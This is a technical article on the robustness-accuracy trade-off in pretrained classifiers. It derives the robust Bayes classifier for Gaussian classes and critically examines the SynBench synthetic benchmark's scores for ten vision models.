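# Measuring the robustness-accuracy trade-off of large pretrained models with synthetic test data

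## The trade-off and the case for generated tests

A pretrained model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a very large collection of images or text, and that other people then adapt to their own tasks, such as sorting photographs or flagging abusive comments. Accuracy is the model's ability to classify ordinary inputs correctly. Robustness is its ability to keep doing so after small changes to the input that would not alter a person's answer. Since at least 2018, researchers have disagreed over whether a model has to give up some accuracy to become more robust. Most measure both properties on real photographs and sentences, but some use inputs that a formula, a program or another model generates.

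The gap between accuracy and robustness can be very large. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 93.8% of the test photographs correctly. When they let an attack algorithm shift each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

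Sentence classifiers fail in the same way, though less completely. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise hate speech. It classified 77.5% of the test texts correctly. When two attack programs, TextFooler and A2T, swapped words for near-synonyms, accuracy fell to 39.5%, averaged across the two attacks.

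### Accuracy, budget and margin

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, which is 93.8% and 77.5% in these examples. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified perturbation or attack, which is 0.0% and 39.5%. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, this is usually a distance, measured either by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where no pixel value may change by more than ε, or by the $\ell_2$ norm, where ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Text has no equally natural distance, so TextFooler and A2T accept a substitution only if a separate model rates the new sentence as close in meaning to the old one.

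Yang and colleagues write the robust accuracy of a classifier $g$ as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,g(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x\,\right].$$

Robust accuracy counts an input only if the model is correct under every permitted change to it. An attack program tries only some of those changes, so the accuracy it measures is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

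The margin of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest change that flips the label. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose margin exceeds ε, so the margins of the correctly classified inputs determine robust accuracy at every budget. The exact margin is very hard to compute for a deep network, but for a linear classifier $\text{sign}(w^\top x+b)$ it is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_2$.

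That shortcut is why much of the work on pretrained models looks at their representations, or embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a model turns its inputs. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on those vectors while the model itself stays frozen, and its margins can be computed in one line of arithmetic. These margins are distances between vectors, though, and a small edit to an image can move its vector a long way, so a wide margin does not by itself guarantee robustness to small changes in the pixels. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, to the inputs of six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta and found that the embeddings were generally not robust.

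### Three relations with one name

Researchers use "robustness-accuracy trade-off" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

- A trade-off between classifiers: the data stay fixed and the classifier varies. If the most robust classifier for a task has lower standard accuracy than the most accurate one, the task forces a choice.
- A trade-off between tasks: the classifier is always the best possible one, and the task varies from hard to easy. Accuracy and some measure of margin then trace out a curve.
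- A trade-off between models: someone lines up finished models on a leaderboard and checks whether the more accurate ones are easier to attack.

A result about one of these does not establish another. The clearest demonstration comes from SynBench, a test for image models built on Gaussian data and described in *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024). When two classes form Gaussian clouds with the same spread in every direction, the best classifier for unperturbed inputs is also the best for perturbed inputs, whatever the perturbation budget ε. Yet as the clouds move apart and accuracy rises, the average scaled margin (the margin divided by the distance from a class centre to the boundary) falls. The curve of margin against accuracy therefore slopes downward across tasks, even though no task involves a trade-off between classifiers. When the spread differs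 by direction, the best classifiers for unperturbed and perturbed inputs can differ, because the optimal boundary rotates as ε grows, widening typical margins at the expense of accuracy.

Leaderboards raise a different problem. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 networks built for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, by the smallest distortion that an attack needed to force a wrong label. Among the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accurate) was the hardest to fool and NASNet (2017, 82.7%) the easiest. They fitted

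$$\ell_\infty \text{ distortion} = \left[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})+6.2\,\right]\times 10^{-2},$$

under which halving the error rate costs 0.02 of distortion, roughly 60% of AlexNet's total.

The line passes through only six of the 18 networks, the ones on the Pareto frontier, so it doesn't establish a general law. A network is on that frontier if no other beats it on both accuracy and robustness. The frontier slopes downward by definition, and only its logarithmic shape is a finding. MobileNet-0.50, which is 59.1% accurate and among the most fragile networks, is far from the line. The networks also differ in architecture, which Su and colleagues found to matter more than size. Their study describes the choice available to someone picking a network in 2018, but it doesn't establish whether a more robust NASNet was possible.

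The same caution applies to newer comparisons. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about images. Llama is less accurate on clean images, and its accuracy drops less under attack. But the two models differ in design and training data, and a smaller drop is easier for a model that gets fewer answers right to begin with.

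### Can one classifier have both?

People have argued most about the trade-off between classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where this trade-off is provably unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all $d$ has variance $1/d$, so with $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$ its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. For $d = 10{,}000$, that means $\eta = 0.03$.

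If an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this example, the strong feature hardly moves, but the mean of each weak feature flips from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average of the weak features then drops to 1% or less. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Their theorem covers every classifier. If standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% robust. The strong feature indicates the wrong label in 5% of natural inputs, and a classifier with a total error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of those. After the attack, the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct look exactly like that 5%, but with the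 opposite label. The classifier is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data would not help, since the conflict lies in the distribution.

Yang and colleagues replied that classes of photographs are well separated. In four image datasets, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in the training set is 0.212 apart, compared with a customary perturbation budget of 0.031. Apart from a handful of duplicates and noisy images, the gap is more than twice the customary budget in all four datasets. If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because moving an input by less than $r$ leaves it nearest to its original class. This argument does not apply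 to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap, since normal distributions have unbounded tails, and because its attacker has a budget as large as the distance between the means of the weak features.

The reply proves only that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to a complete class, such as every possible cat, whereas training supplies a finite sample. The measured distances are also only between images in the datasets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, the most robust network reached 48.6% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised robust accuracy to 52.3% and standard accuracy to 84.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to current training methods. They may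 be right, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a reason for doubt. It describes a family of tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. One algorithm always learns perfect standard accuracy on these tasks, but no algorithm averages even 51% robust accuracy.

So the trade-off can be inherent in the data when classes overlap, and it can still arise from learning when they are separated. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that pretraining a simplified transformer against attacks can lower its standard accuracy even with unlimited data. Gaussian classes overlap, so this result does not contradict the argument from separation.

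The most direct evidence for a large pretrained model in use comes from *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* by Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned one vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, with seven methods and repeatedly tested it during fine-tuning with attacks on a budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, standard accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Because the starting model and the data stay the same throughout, this is a trade-off between classifiers, specifically those that ordinary fine-tuning passes through, none of which were trained against attacks.

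Results for language models are more mixed. Turbal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a related dataset before fine-tuning it to detect gender bias. Its standard accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1% while its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 41.3%, but GPT-2-large gained slightly on both.

How much standard accuracy a model loses in becoming robust also depends heavily on the method. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Averaged over 16 datasets, CLIP has 69.8% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. FARE, an existing method that fine-tunes the model on attacked images, gives 56.2% standard and 52.8% robust accuracy. Their own method keeps the weights frozen and intervenes only at the input and in the first attention block. They report 67.0% standard and 57.2% robust accuracy for it, but the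 robust figure is somewhat doubtful because a simpler attack in the same paper lowers it to 53.5%. Judged by the lowest result for each, the two methods are about equally robust, but the new one still has nearly 11 points more standard accuracy.

### Why generate the test data

Almost all of these numbers come from natural benchmarks, test sets that people collected from the world or wrote themselves. Nobody knows the distribution behind such a set, so nobody knows the best combination of standard and robust accuracy that a classifier could reach on it. This is a large part of why the dispute has lasted. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has a known distribution, so the limit on the two accuracies can be proved.

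Generated test data come in three kinds, which differ mainly in where the label comes from.

- Samples from a formula. SynBench picks a class, draws a point from that class's Gaussian cloud and feeds it to the model as if it were an image. The label is exact, and the "image" looks like nothing.
- Items built by rule. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets*, introduced SynTextBench, a program that strings together words from positive, negative and neutral lists. The list it draws on fixes the label.
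- Output of a generative model. An image generator or a language model receives a class name or an instruction and produces the item. The results look most like natural data, and their labels are the least certain, since the generator may not have produced what the prompt asked for.

The first reason Ko and colleagues give for generating test data is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Public test sets end up in web-scale training collections, and even an unpublished one leaks once an evaluator sends it to a company's model over the internet. Freshly generated samples avoid this, although a developer could still train on samples made with the same recipe. Generating the inputs also protects privacy, because the auditor has no confidential text or images to hand over.

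Another problem is the amount of testing required. CLIP's developers reported results on 27 datasets, and those of PLEX, a later family of models, reported results on more than 40. Even results on that many datasets can mislead. Ko and colleagues point out that ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, beats the smaller ViT-B/16 on 23 of 27 linear-probe tasks but does worse on food pictures, X-rays and magnetic resonance scans. A model's poor result on one of these datasets may be due to the model or to the dataset.

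A generator also lets testers control difficulty. SynTextBench raises the proportion of neutral words from 0 to 95% in steps of five points, which gives 20 datasets designed to differ only in that proportion. Ko and colleagues argue that testers lack this control when a language model writes the test. They also object that the test may favour that model if it is among those being tested, and that auditors without access to the model cannot repeat the work.

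The best possible accuracy is known only for test data sampled from a formula. Suppose the best possible classifier separates the raw Gaussian points with 90% accuracy, while a linear probe on the model's representations reaches 60%. The model has then lost information that the raw points contained, and labelling errors can't explain the gap. The best classifier under attack is also known for Gaussian data, so robustness can be compared in the same way. For sentences built from rules, a simple sentiment-scoring algorithm can tell the positive ones from the negative ones to some degree. This proves that the task is solvable and gives a lower bound on the best possible score, but not the score itself.

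## A Gaussian task whose best classifier is known

SynBench uses a Gaussian task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that occur equally often. Inputs from class +1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred at $\mu_1$, and inputs from class −1 follow one centred at $\mu_2$. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The midpoint between the centres is $m=(\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$, and half the difference between them is $\tilde\mu=(\mu_1-\mu_2)/2$. The centres therefore lie at $+\tilde\mu$ and $-\tilde\mu$ relative to the midpoint.

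If nobody tampers with the inputs, the best classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which predicts the sign of $(x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tilde\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which the clouds are narrow, because even a small gap between the centres separates the classes well there.

### The best classifier under attack

Now let an attacker move every input by up to ε in Euclidean distance. The classifier with the lowest possible error under this attack is the robust Bayes classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, were the first to derive it for two Gaussian classes with a general shared covariance. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, put it in a compact form:

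$$f_\varepsilon(x)=\text{sign}\left[(x-m)^\top w\right],\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde\mu-z),$$

$$z=\underset{\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\text{argmin}}\;(\tilde\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde\mu-z).$$

This is Fisher's rule with $\tilde\mu-z$ in place of $\tilde\mu$, and at ε = 0 the two rules are identical. In their proof, Dan and colleagues explain where $z$ comes from.

Suppose the attacker shifts every input of class +1 by the same vector $-z$ and every input of class −1 by $+z$. The classes are still Gaussian, but half the difference between their centres is now $\tilde\mu-z$. An attacker who can choose a different shift for each input does at least as much damage, so no classifier can have a lower robust error than the lowest ordinary error on the shifted classes. This lowest error depends only on how far apart the shifted centres are relative to the spread, and the $z$ in the formula brings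 them as close together as the budget allows. Fisher's rule for the shifted classes is $f_\varepsilon$.

We still have to show that $f_\varepsilon$ achieves this bound. Its boundary is flat, so the most damaging change to any input is a step of length ε straight towards the boundary. The optimal $z$ has length ε and is perpendicular to the boundary, so the lazy attack is also the strongest attack on $f_\varepsilon$. All of this assumes that ε is smaller than the length of $\tilde\mu$. If ε is larger, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than guessing.

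The bound covers every classifier, so even a deep network cannot beat a flat boundary on this task. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the same result by pairing inputs from opposite classes that an attacker could move to a common point. Any classifier can classify at most one input in each pair correctly under attack.

Their pairing argument also works on photographs. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in three datasets, including CIFAR-10, and computed the lowest error any classifier could have on those images under attack. Networks trained against attacks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. However, this minimum applies only to the 4,000 images sampled from each dataset, whereas the formula for Gaussian classes gives the minimum for the whole distribution.

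### Margin, accuracy and scaled margin

Ko and colleagues derived four quantities from this classifier. Two of them, the margin and the scaled margin, apply to a single input:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{|(x-m)^\top w|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \text{scaled margin}=\frac{|(x-m)^\top w|}{\tilde\mu^\top w}.$$

An input exactly as far from the boundary as its class centre therefore has a scaled margin of 1.

The other two describe the whole task. For inputs of class +1, the score $(x-m)^\top w$ has a normal distribution with mean $\tilde\mu^\top w$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. Class −1 is the mirror image. The standard accuracy is therefore

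$$a=\Phi(t),\qquad t=\frac{\tilde\mu^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}},$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. In other words, $t$ is the distance from the centre to the boundary, measured in standard deviations. An attack with budget ε brings the boundary closer by ε, so the robust accuracy of any linear classifier through the midpoint is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^\top w-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

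The last quantity is the average scaled margin of the inputs that the classifier gets right. Divide the score of a class +1 input by $\tilde\mu^\top w$. The result is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation $1/t$, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. So the task is to find the mean of a normal variable after discarding its negative values, which statisticians call a truncated normal. For a mean $\nu$ and standard deviation $s$, the answer is $\nu+s\,\varphi(\nu/s)/\Phi(\nu/s)$, where φ is the standard normal density. Substituting $\nu=1$ and $s=1/t$ gives

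$$1+\frac{\varphi(t)}{t\,\Phi(t)}=1+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(a))}{a\,\Phi^{-1}(a)}.$$

The formula no longer depends on the covariance, the budget or the positions of the centres, only on the accuracy $a$. This makes it convenient as a reference curve, but also means the curve carries less information about robustness than it seems to.

### A task that forces a choice

A two-dimensional example shows a trade-off between classifiers. Let $\tilde\mu=(1,\,0.5)$, and let the clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second.

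The second coordinate predicts the class much better than the first. Its class centres are 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is 99.4% accurate, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first. The second coordinate is also much easier to attack. A shift of 0.5 moves its class centres to the midpoint and reduces that classifier's accuracy to 50%, while the classifier that uses only the first coordinate is still 69% accurate.

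Fisher's rule has the weights $w=(1,\,12.5)$, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. For a budget of 0.5, the attacker's best common shift is $z\approx(0.23,\,0.44)$, and the robust Bayes classifier has the weights $w\approx(0.77,\,1.45)$. Its boundary is turned by about 23 degrees relative to Fisher's. The formulas give these values for three classifiers on the same data:

| Budget ε the classifier is built for | Standard accuracy | Distance from centre to boundary | Robust accuracy at budget 0.5 | Average scaled margin |
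|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.58 | 64% | 1.004 |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 0.64 | 72% | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 0.91 | 79% | 1.043 |

No classifier can have both 99.6% standard accuracy and 79% robust accuracy here. Building the classifier for a budget of 0.25 raises robust accuracy by eight points and lowers standard accuracy by only about a tenth of a point. Increasing the budget to 0.5 raises robust accuracy by another seven points but lowers standard accuracy by almost three more.

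A recent theorem also suggests that small budgets need not reduce accuracy much. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier may take almost any shape. They proved that the distance between the robust classifier and the ordinary Bayes classifier is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or of order $\varepsilon$ when the Bayes classifier is regular enough. Their "geometric accuracy" is a distance between classifiers, not a share of correct answers, so the theorem doesn't directly give the number of points of accuracy lost at a given budget.

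### When the choice disappears

The conflict in the example comes from the unequal spread. If the clouds are round instead, so that $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then the $z$ in the formula is the point closest to $\tilde\mu$ that the attacker can reach, and it lies in the direction of $\tilde\mu$. The weights $w$ therefore get shorter but still point in the direction of $\tilde\mu$. Their length doesn't affect the predictions, because the classifier uses only the sign of the score. The same classifier is therefore best at every budget, and its robust accuracy is $\Phi((\|\tilde\mu\|_2-\varepsilon)/\sigma)$.

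Round clouds are enough here only because the attacker's budget is also round. Bhagoji and colleagues showed more generally that a single classifier is optimal at all budgets when the budget has the same shape as the clouds. If the attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to ε (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the best classifier for round clouds ignores every coordinate in which $\tilde\mu$ is smaller than ε, because the attacker can erase those coordinates completely. The attacker erases the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues in the same way.

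Dan and colleagues give an extreme example of this mismatch. They compare two tasks in $d$ dimensions, where each class is a spherical Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate and the attack has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $6/\sqrt d$. In the first task, every coordinate of $\tilde\mu$ is $6/\sqrt d$. In the second, one coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. The best standard accuracy is the same in both tasks, almost 100%. Under attack, no classifier does better than random guessing on the first task, but almost perfect accuracy is still possible on the second when $d$ is large.

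Equal class sizes matter too. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the robust Bayes classifier for round clouds of any relative frequency. If a share π of the inputs belongs to class +1, the classifier (with the midpoint at the origin and σ = 1) is

$$\text{sign}\left[x^\top\tilde\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\tilde\mu\|_2}\right)-\frac{q}{2}\right],\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

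When the two classes are equally likely, $q$ is zero and ε does not affect the prediction. Otherwise, the boundary moves further towards the rare class as ε grows, without rotating.

One example in the paper has a rare class with 20% of the inputs, a $\tilde\mu$ of length 1 and a budget of 0.5. With these values, the formulas give 88.8% standard and 79.2% robust accuracy for the ordinary Bayes classifier, and 86.3% and 81.4% for the robust one. Always predicting the common class would score 80% on both, so under attack the ordinary classifier is less accurate than one that ignores the input.

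A third class can make the change abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues placed three Gaussian classes along a line, with 30% of the inputs in the middle one, and found a case in which the classifier becomes more robust by never predicting the middle class.

### Why the reference curve slopes down

The standard SynBench data have two equally frequent classes, round clouds and a Euclidean budget, so no task on the reference curve forces a choice between classifiers. Only the distance between the centres varies from task to task. With a variance of 1, three of these tasks look like this:

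| Standard accuracy | Distance from centre to boundary | Average margin | Average scaled margin | Robust accuracy at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1.95 | 51% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 78% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 97% |

Both averages cover only correctly classified inputs. As the clouds move apart, standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the average margin all rise, but the scaled margin falls. It falls because it is the average margin divided by the distance from the centre, which grows faster. From the first row to the last, the average margin becomes about 2.3 times as large and the distance about 4.4 times.

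Leaving out the errors also affects the shape of the curve. If a misclassified input counted as a negative margin, the average scaled margin would be exactly 1 for every task and the curve would be flat. In a hard task, many inputs land on the wrong side of the boundary, and dropping them raises the average. At 55% accuracy the formula gives an average of 6.7, although the typical correct input in that task is closer to the boundary than in any of the three tasks above.

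*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the method, states that the formula "directly gives a robustness-accuracy tradeoff", and the 2024 paper repeats the claim. In the usual sense of the term, this is wrong for these data because the curve compares different tasks, and the more accurate tasks are also more robust at any fixed budget that leaves the classes distinguishable.

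The curve also fails to show a real trade-off where there is one. In the two-dimensional example, moving from Fisher's rule to the classifier built for ε = 0.5 increased the distance from the centre to the boundary by 57%, but the scaled margin by only 4%. The scaled margin rises by the same amount if one keeps Fisher's rule and makes the task harder by shrinking $\tilde\mu$ to about (0.68, 0.34). In both cases accuracy drops to 96.6% and the average scaled margin is 1.043, so they sit at the same point on the curve. But robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is 79% for the classifier built for ε = 0.5 and 31% for Fisher's rule on the harder task.

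Scaling is still useful because Ko and colleagues want to compare margins in the raw data with margins in a model's representations, and the two have no common unit. Multiplying every vector a model produces by ten would multiply every margin by ten without making the model more robust. Dividing each margin by the distance from the centre removes this effect. The curve can then serve as a common reference for the SynBench-Score, as long as readers don't take its height to be the amount of perturbation a classifier can withstand.

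The budget ε also matters again once the points have passed through a model. A network generally stretches a round cloud more in some directions than in others, so the covariance of the representations is no longer a multiple of the identity. The robust Bayes classifier can then depend on ε, as it does in the two-dimensional example, even though a single classifier was best for the raw inputs at every budget.

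## Scoring image models on Gaussian data

SynBench tests a pretrained image model by checking how well a classifier can still tell the two Gaussian classes apart using the model's representations. A real dataset tests a model at only one level of difficulty, so Ko and colleagues use 50 tasks that range from nearly impossible to trivial.

### From noise images to a score

Each task has its own separation $s$, the distance from either class centre to the midpoint between them. The separations run from 0.1 to 5 in steps of 0.1, and the tester does the following for each one.

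1. Generate the images. Draw every pixel value independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is $s/\sqrt d$ in class +1 and $-s/\sqrt d$ in class −1, where $d$ is the number of pixel values in an image. Both classes also share a small constant offset.
2. Feed the images to the model and save the representations. One set of images is for fitting a classifier and another 2,048 are for testing it.
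3. Fit a Gaussian to each class of representations. The average vector of a class is its centre, and the spread of the vectors around their own centres gives one covariance matrix for both classes.
4. Choose a budget ε and put the fitted centres and covariance into the formula for the robust Bayes classifier.
5. Classify the test representations. Record the accuracy $a$ and the average scaled margin $b$ of the ones that the classifier gets right.

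The raw images don't require such an experiment. The best accuracy on them is Φ(s), which ranges from 54% to almost 100%, and the reference curve gives the corresponding scaled margin.

The last step combines the 50 pairs of numbers. The tester picks a threshold accuracy $a_T$, usually 0.7. For every level $u$ between $a_T$ and 1, the program averages the scaled margins over all the tasks, and a task counts as zero if its accuracy does not exceed $u$:

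$$E(u)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} b_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i>u],\qquad \text{SynBench-Score}=\frac{\int_{a_T}^1 E_{\text{model}}(u)\,du}{\int_{a_T}^1 E_{\text{raw}}(u)\,du}.$$

A score of 1 means that the representations match the reference, and a score of 0 means that the classifier exceeded the threshold on none of the tasks.

The integrals look more complicated than they are. Task $i$ adds $b_i$ to the average at every level from $a_T$ up to its own accuracy $a_i$ and nothing above that, so the area is

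$$\int_{a_T}^{1}E(u)\,du=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} b_i\,\max(a_i-a_T,\,0).$$

The score is the average over tasks of the scaled margin times the amount by which accuracy exceeds the threshold. On raw images, a task with 90% accuracy contributes 0.20 × 1.15 = 0.23 to the sum. A task with 75% accuracy has a larger scaled margin, 1.63, but contributes only 0.05 × 1.63 = 0.08. A task with 65% accuracy is below the threshold and contributes nothing.

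The reference area depends almost entirely on accuracy. If every scaled margin in the reference were exactly 1, so that only accuracy counted, the area would shrink by about 3%. Half of it comes from the 20 easiest tasks, where the best classifier is at least 99.9% accurate on each. If the representations were also perfectly Gaussian and the fit were exact, their accuracies would determine their scaled margins too, and the score would contain no separate information about robustness.

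### A test of average brightness

The models take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ = 150,528 and $\sqrt d$ is about 388. Even at $s=5$, the easiest task, the class shifts the mean of each colour value by only 0.013, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The classes differ only in this shift, so images from both look like the same coloured static to a person.

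Ko and colleagues print some samples in which one class looks brighter than the other, but they drew these with $s=25$ at a size of 32 × 32. With three colour channels, that shifts each pixel value by 0.45, 35 times the largest shift in the test.

The best classifier averages all the pixel values and checks which side of the midpoint the result falls on. This works because averaging cancels noise. The mean of 150,528 independent values has a standard deviation of only 1/388, so at $s=5$ the two class means lie five standard deviations from the midpoint. A linear classifier can find this average in a model's representation only if the model preserves something close to it. ViT-B/16, for example, first cuts an image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A single patch allows at most 64% accuracy, even on the easiest task, so the model must combine weak evidence from across the image.

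The test therefore measures whether a representation retains the average brightness of a noise image very precisely. Edges, textures and objects play no part in it. Ko and colleagues defend the choice of Gaussians partly by citing earlier work in which mixtures of Gaussians captured the contrasts, textures and object boundaries in patches of photographs. This is fair for Gaussian mixtures in general, but those mixtures had learned from photographs how neighbouring pixels vary together, whereas the pixels within a class are independent in the standard SynBench data.

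### Ten models and two accuracies

The table lists the scores that Ko and colleagues report for ten models at ε = 0 and a threshold of 0.7. They also trained linear probes on the representations of the Gaussian images and measured each probe's accuracy with and without an attack on the input.

| Model | SynBench-Score | Accuracy under attack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res50-SimCLRv2 | 0.66 | 50.1% | 99.8% |
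| Res101-SimCLRv2 | 0.60 | 51.6% | 99.4% |
| ViT-B/16-DINO | 0.55 | 50.4% | 99.3% |
| ViT-B/8-DINO | 0.50 | 49.6% | 98.8% |
| ViT-S/16-DINO | 0.48 | 55.5% | 97.9% |
| ViT-S/8-DINO | 0.40 | 51.1% | 95.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 52.9% | 96.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 52.9% | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.20 | 51.3% | 92.1% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 50.8% | 76.0% |

In the model names, Ti, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large, which range from 5.7 to 304 million parameters. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. DINO and SimCLRv2 are methods for training on images without labels, and the two SimCLRv2 models are convolutional networks rather than transformers. The other four models were trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. All four except ViT-B/16-in21k then had further training on ordinary ImageNet.

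Ko and colleagues conclude from the scores that further training on ImageNet helps, since ViT-B/16 scores 0.33 with it and 0.20 without it. They also conclude that training without labels gives the same architecture a higher score than training with them, 0.55 against 0.33. Size helps up to a point, because ViT-B/16 scores far higher than ViT-Ti/16, but ViT-L/16 scores slightly lower than ViT-B/16. The order of those last two models depends on the budget, as they score the same at ε = 0.5 and ViT-L/16 scores higher at larger budgets.

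The score and the standard accuracy rank the models in almost the same order, as one would expect from a score that consists mostly of accuracy. Only ViT-S/8-DINO is out of place, and the rank correlation is 0.96.

Accuracy under attack is between 49.6% and 55.5% for all ten models, which is about chance, and its rank correlation with the SynBench-Score is about −0.3. The model with the highest score has the second-lowest accuracy under attack. The attack isn't strong. It can change an image by a Euclidean length of at most 0.2, or 0.0005 per pixel value if spread evenly. A standard accuracy of 99.8% is possible only on tasks with $s$ of nearly 3 or more, and on those the best classifier for the raw pixels would still be over 99% accurate under the same attack. So all ten models lose nearly all the robustness available in the raw data, and the SynBench-Score doesn't reflect this loss.

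### How much the fit matters

A model can score below 1 without having lost information, because the tester may have too few images to estimate the covariance of its representations accurately. For ViT-B/16, whose representations are vectors of 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries. The scores in the table come from 2,048 training images per task. When Ko and colleagues increased this number to 32,768 without changing the models, the score of ViT-B/16 rose from 0.33 to 0.59, and that of ViT-L/16 from 0.26 to 0.58. The small sample therefore accounted for at least 0.26 of the original gap of 0.67 between ViT-B/16 and a perfect score.

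Res50-SimCLRv2 ranks first in the table at ε = 0 with a threshold of 0.7, where it scores 0.66. Its score falls to 0.33 with a threshold of 0.75, to 0.09 with 0.8 and to zero with 0.85, where it ties for last place. The zero means that the fitted Gaussian classifier hardly ever got more than 85% of the test images right on any of the 50 tasks. An ordinary linear probe on the same model reached 99.8%, so the representations contain information that the fitted classifier fails to use.

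The high score at 0.7 seems to be a side effect of this failure. The scores at 0.7 and 0.75 imply that the average scaled margin between those two thresholds was at least about 1.9, roughly twice the height of the reference curve there. Scaled margins tend to be large when a classifier is inaccurate, as they are on the reference curve. So a classifier that was poor but still above the threshold on most tasks got the best score of the ten. With 32,768 training images, Res101-SimCLRv2 is ahead of Res50-SimCLRv2, 0.87 to 0.81.

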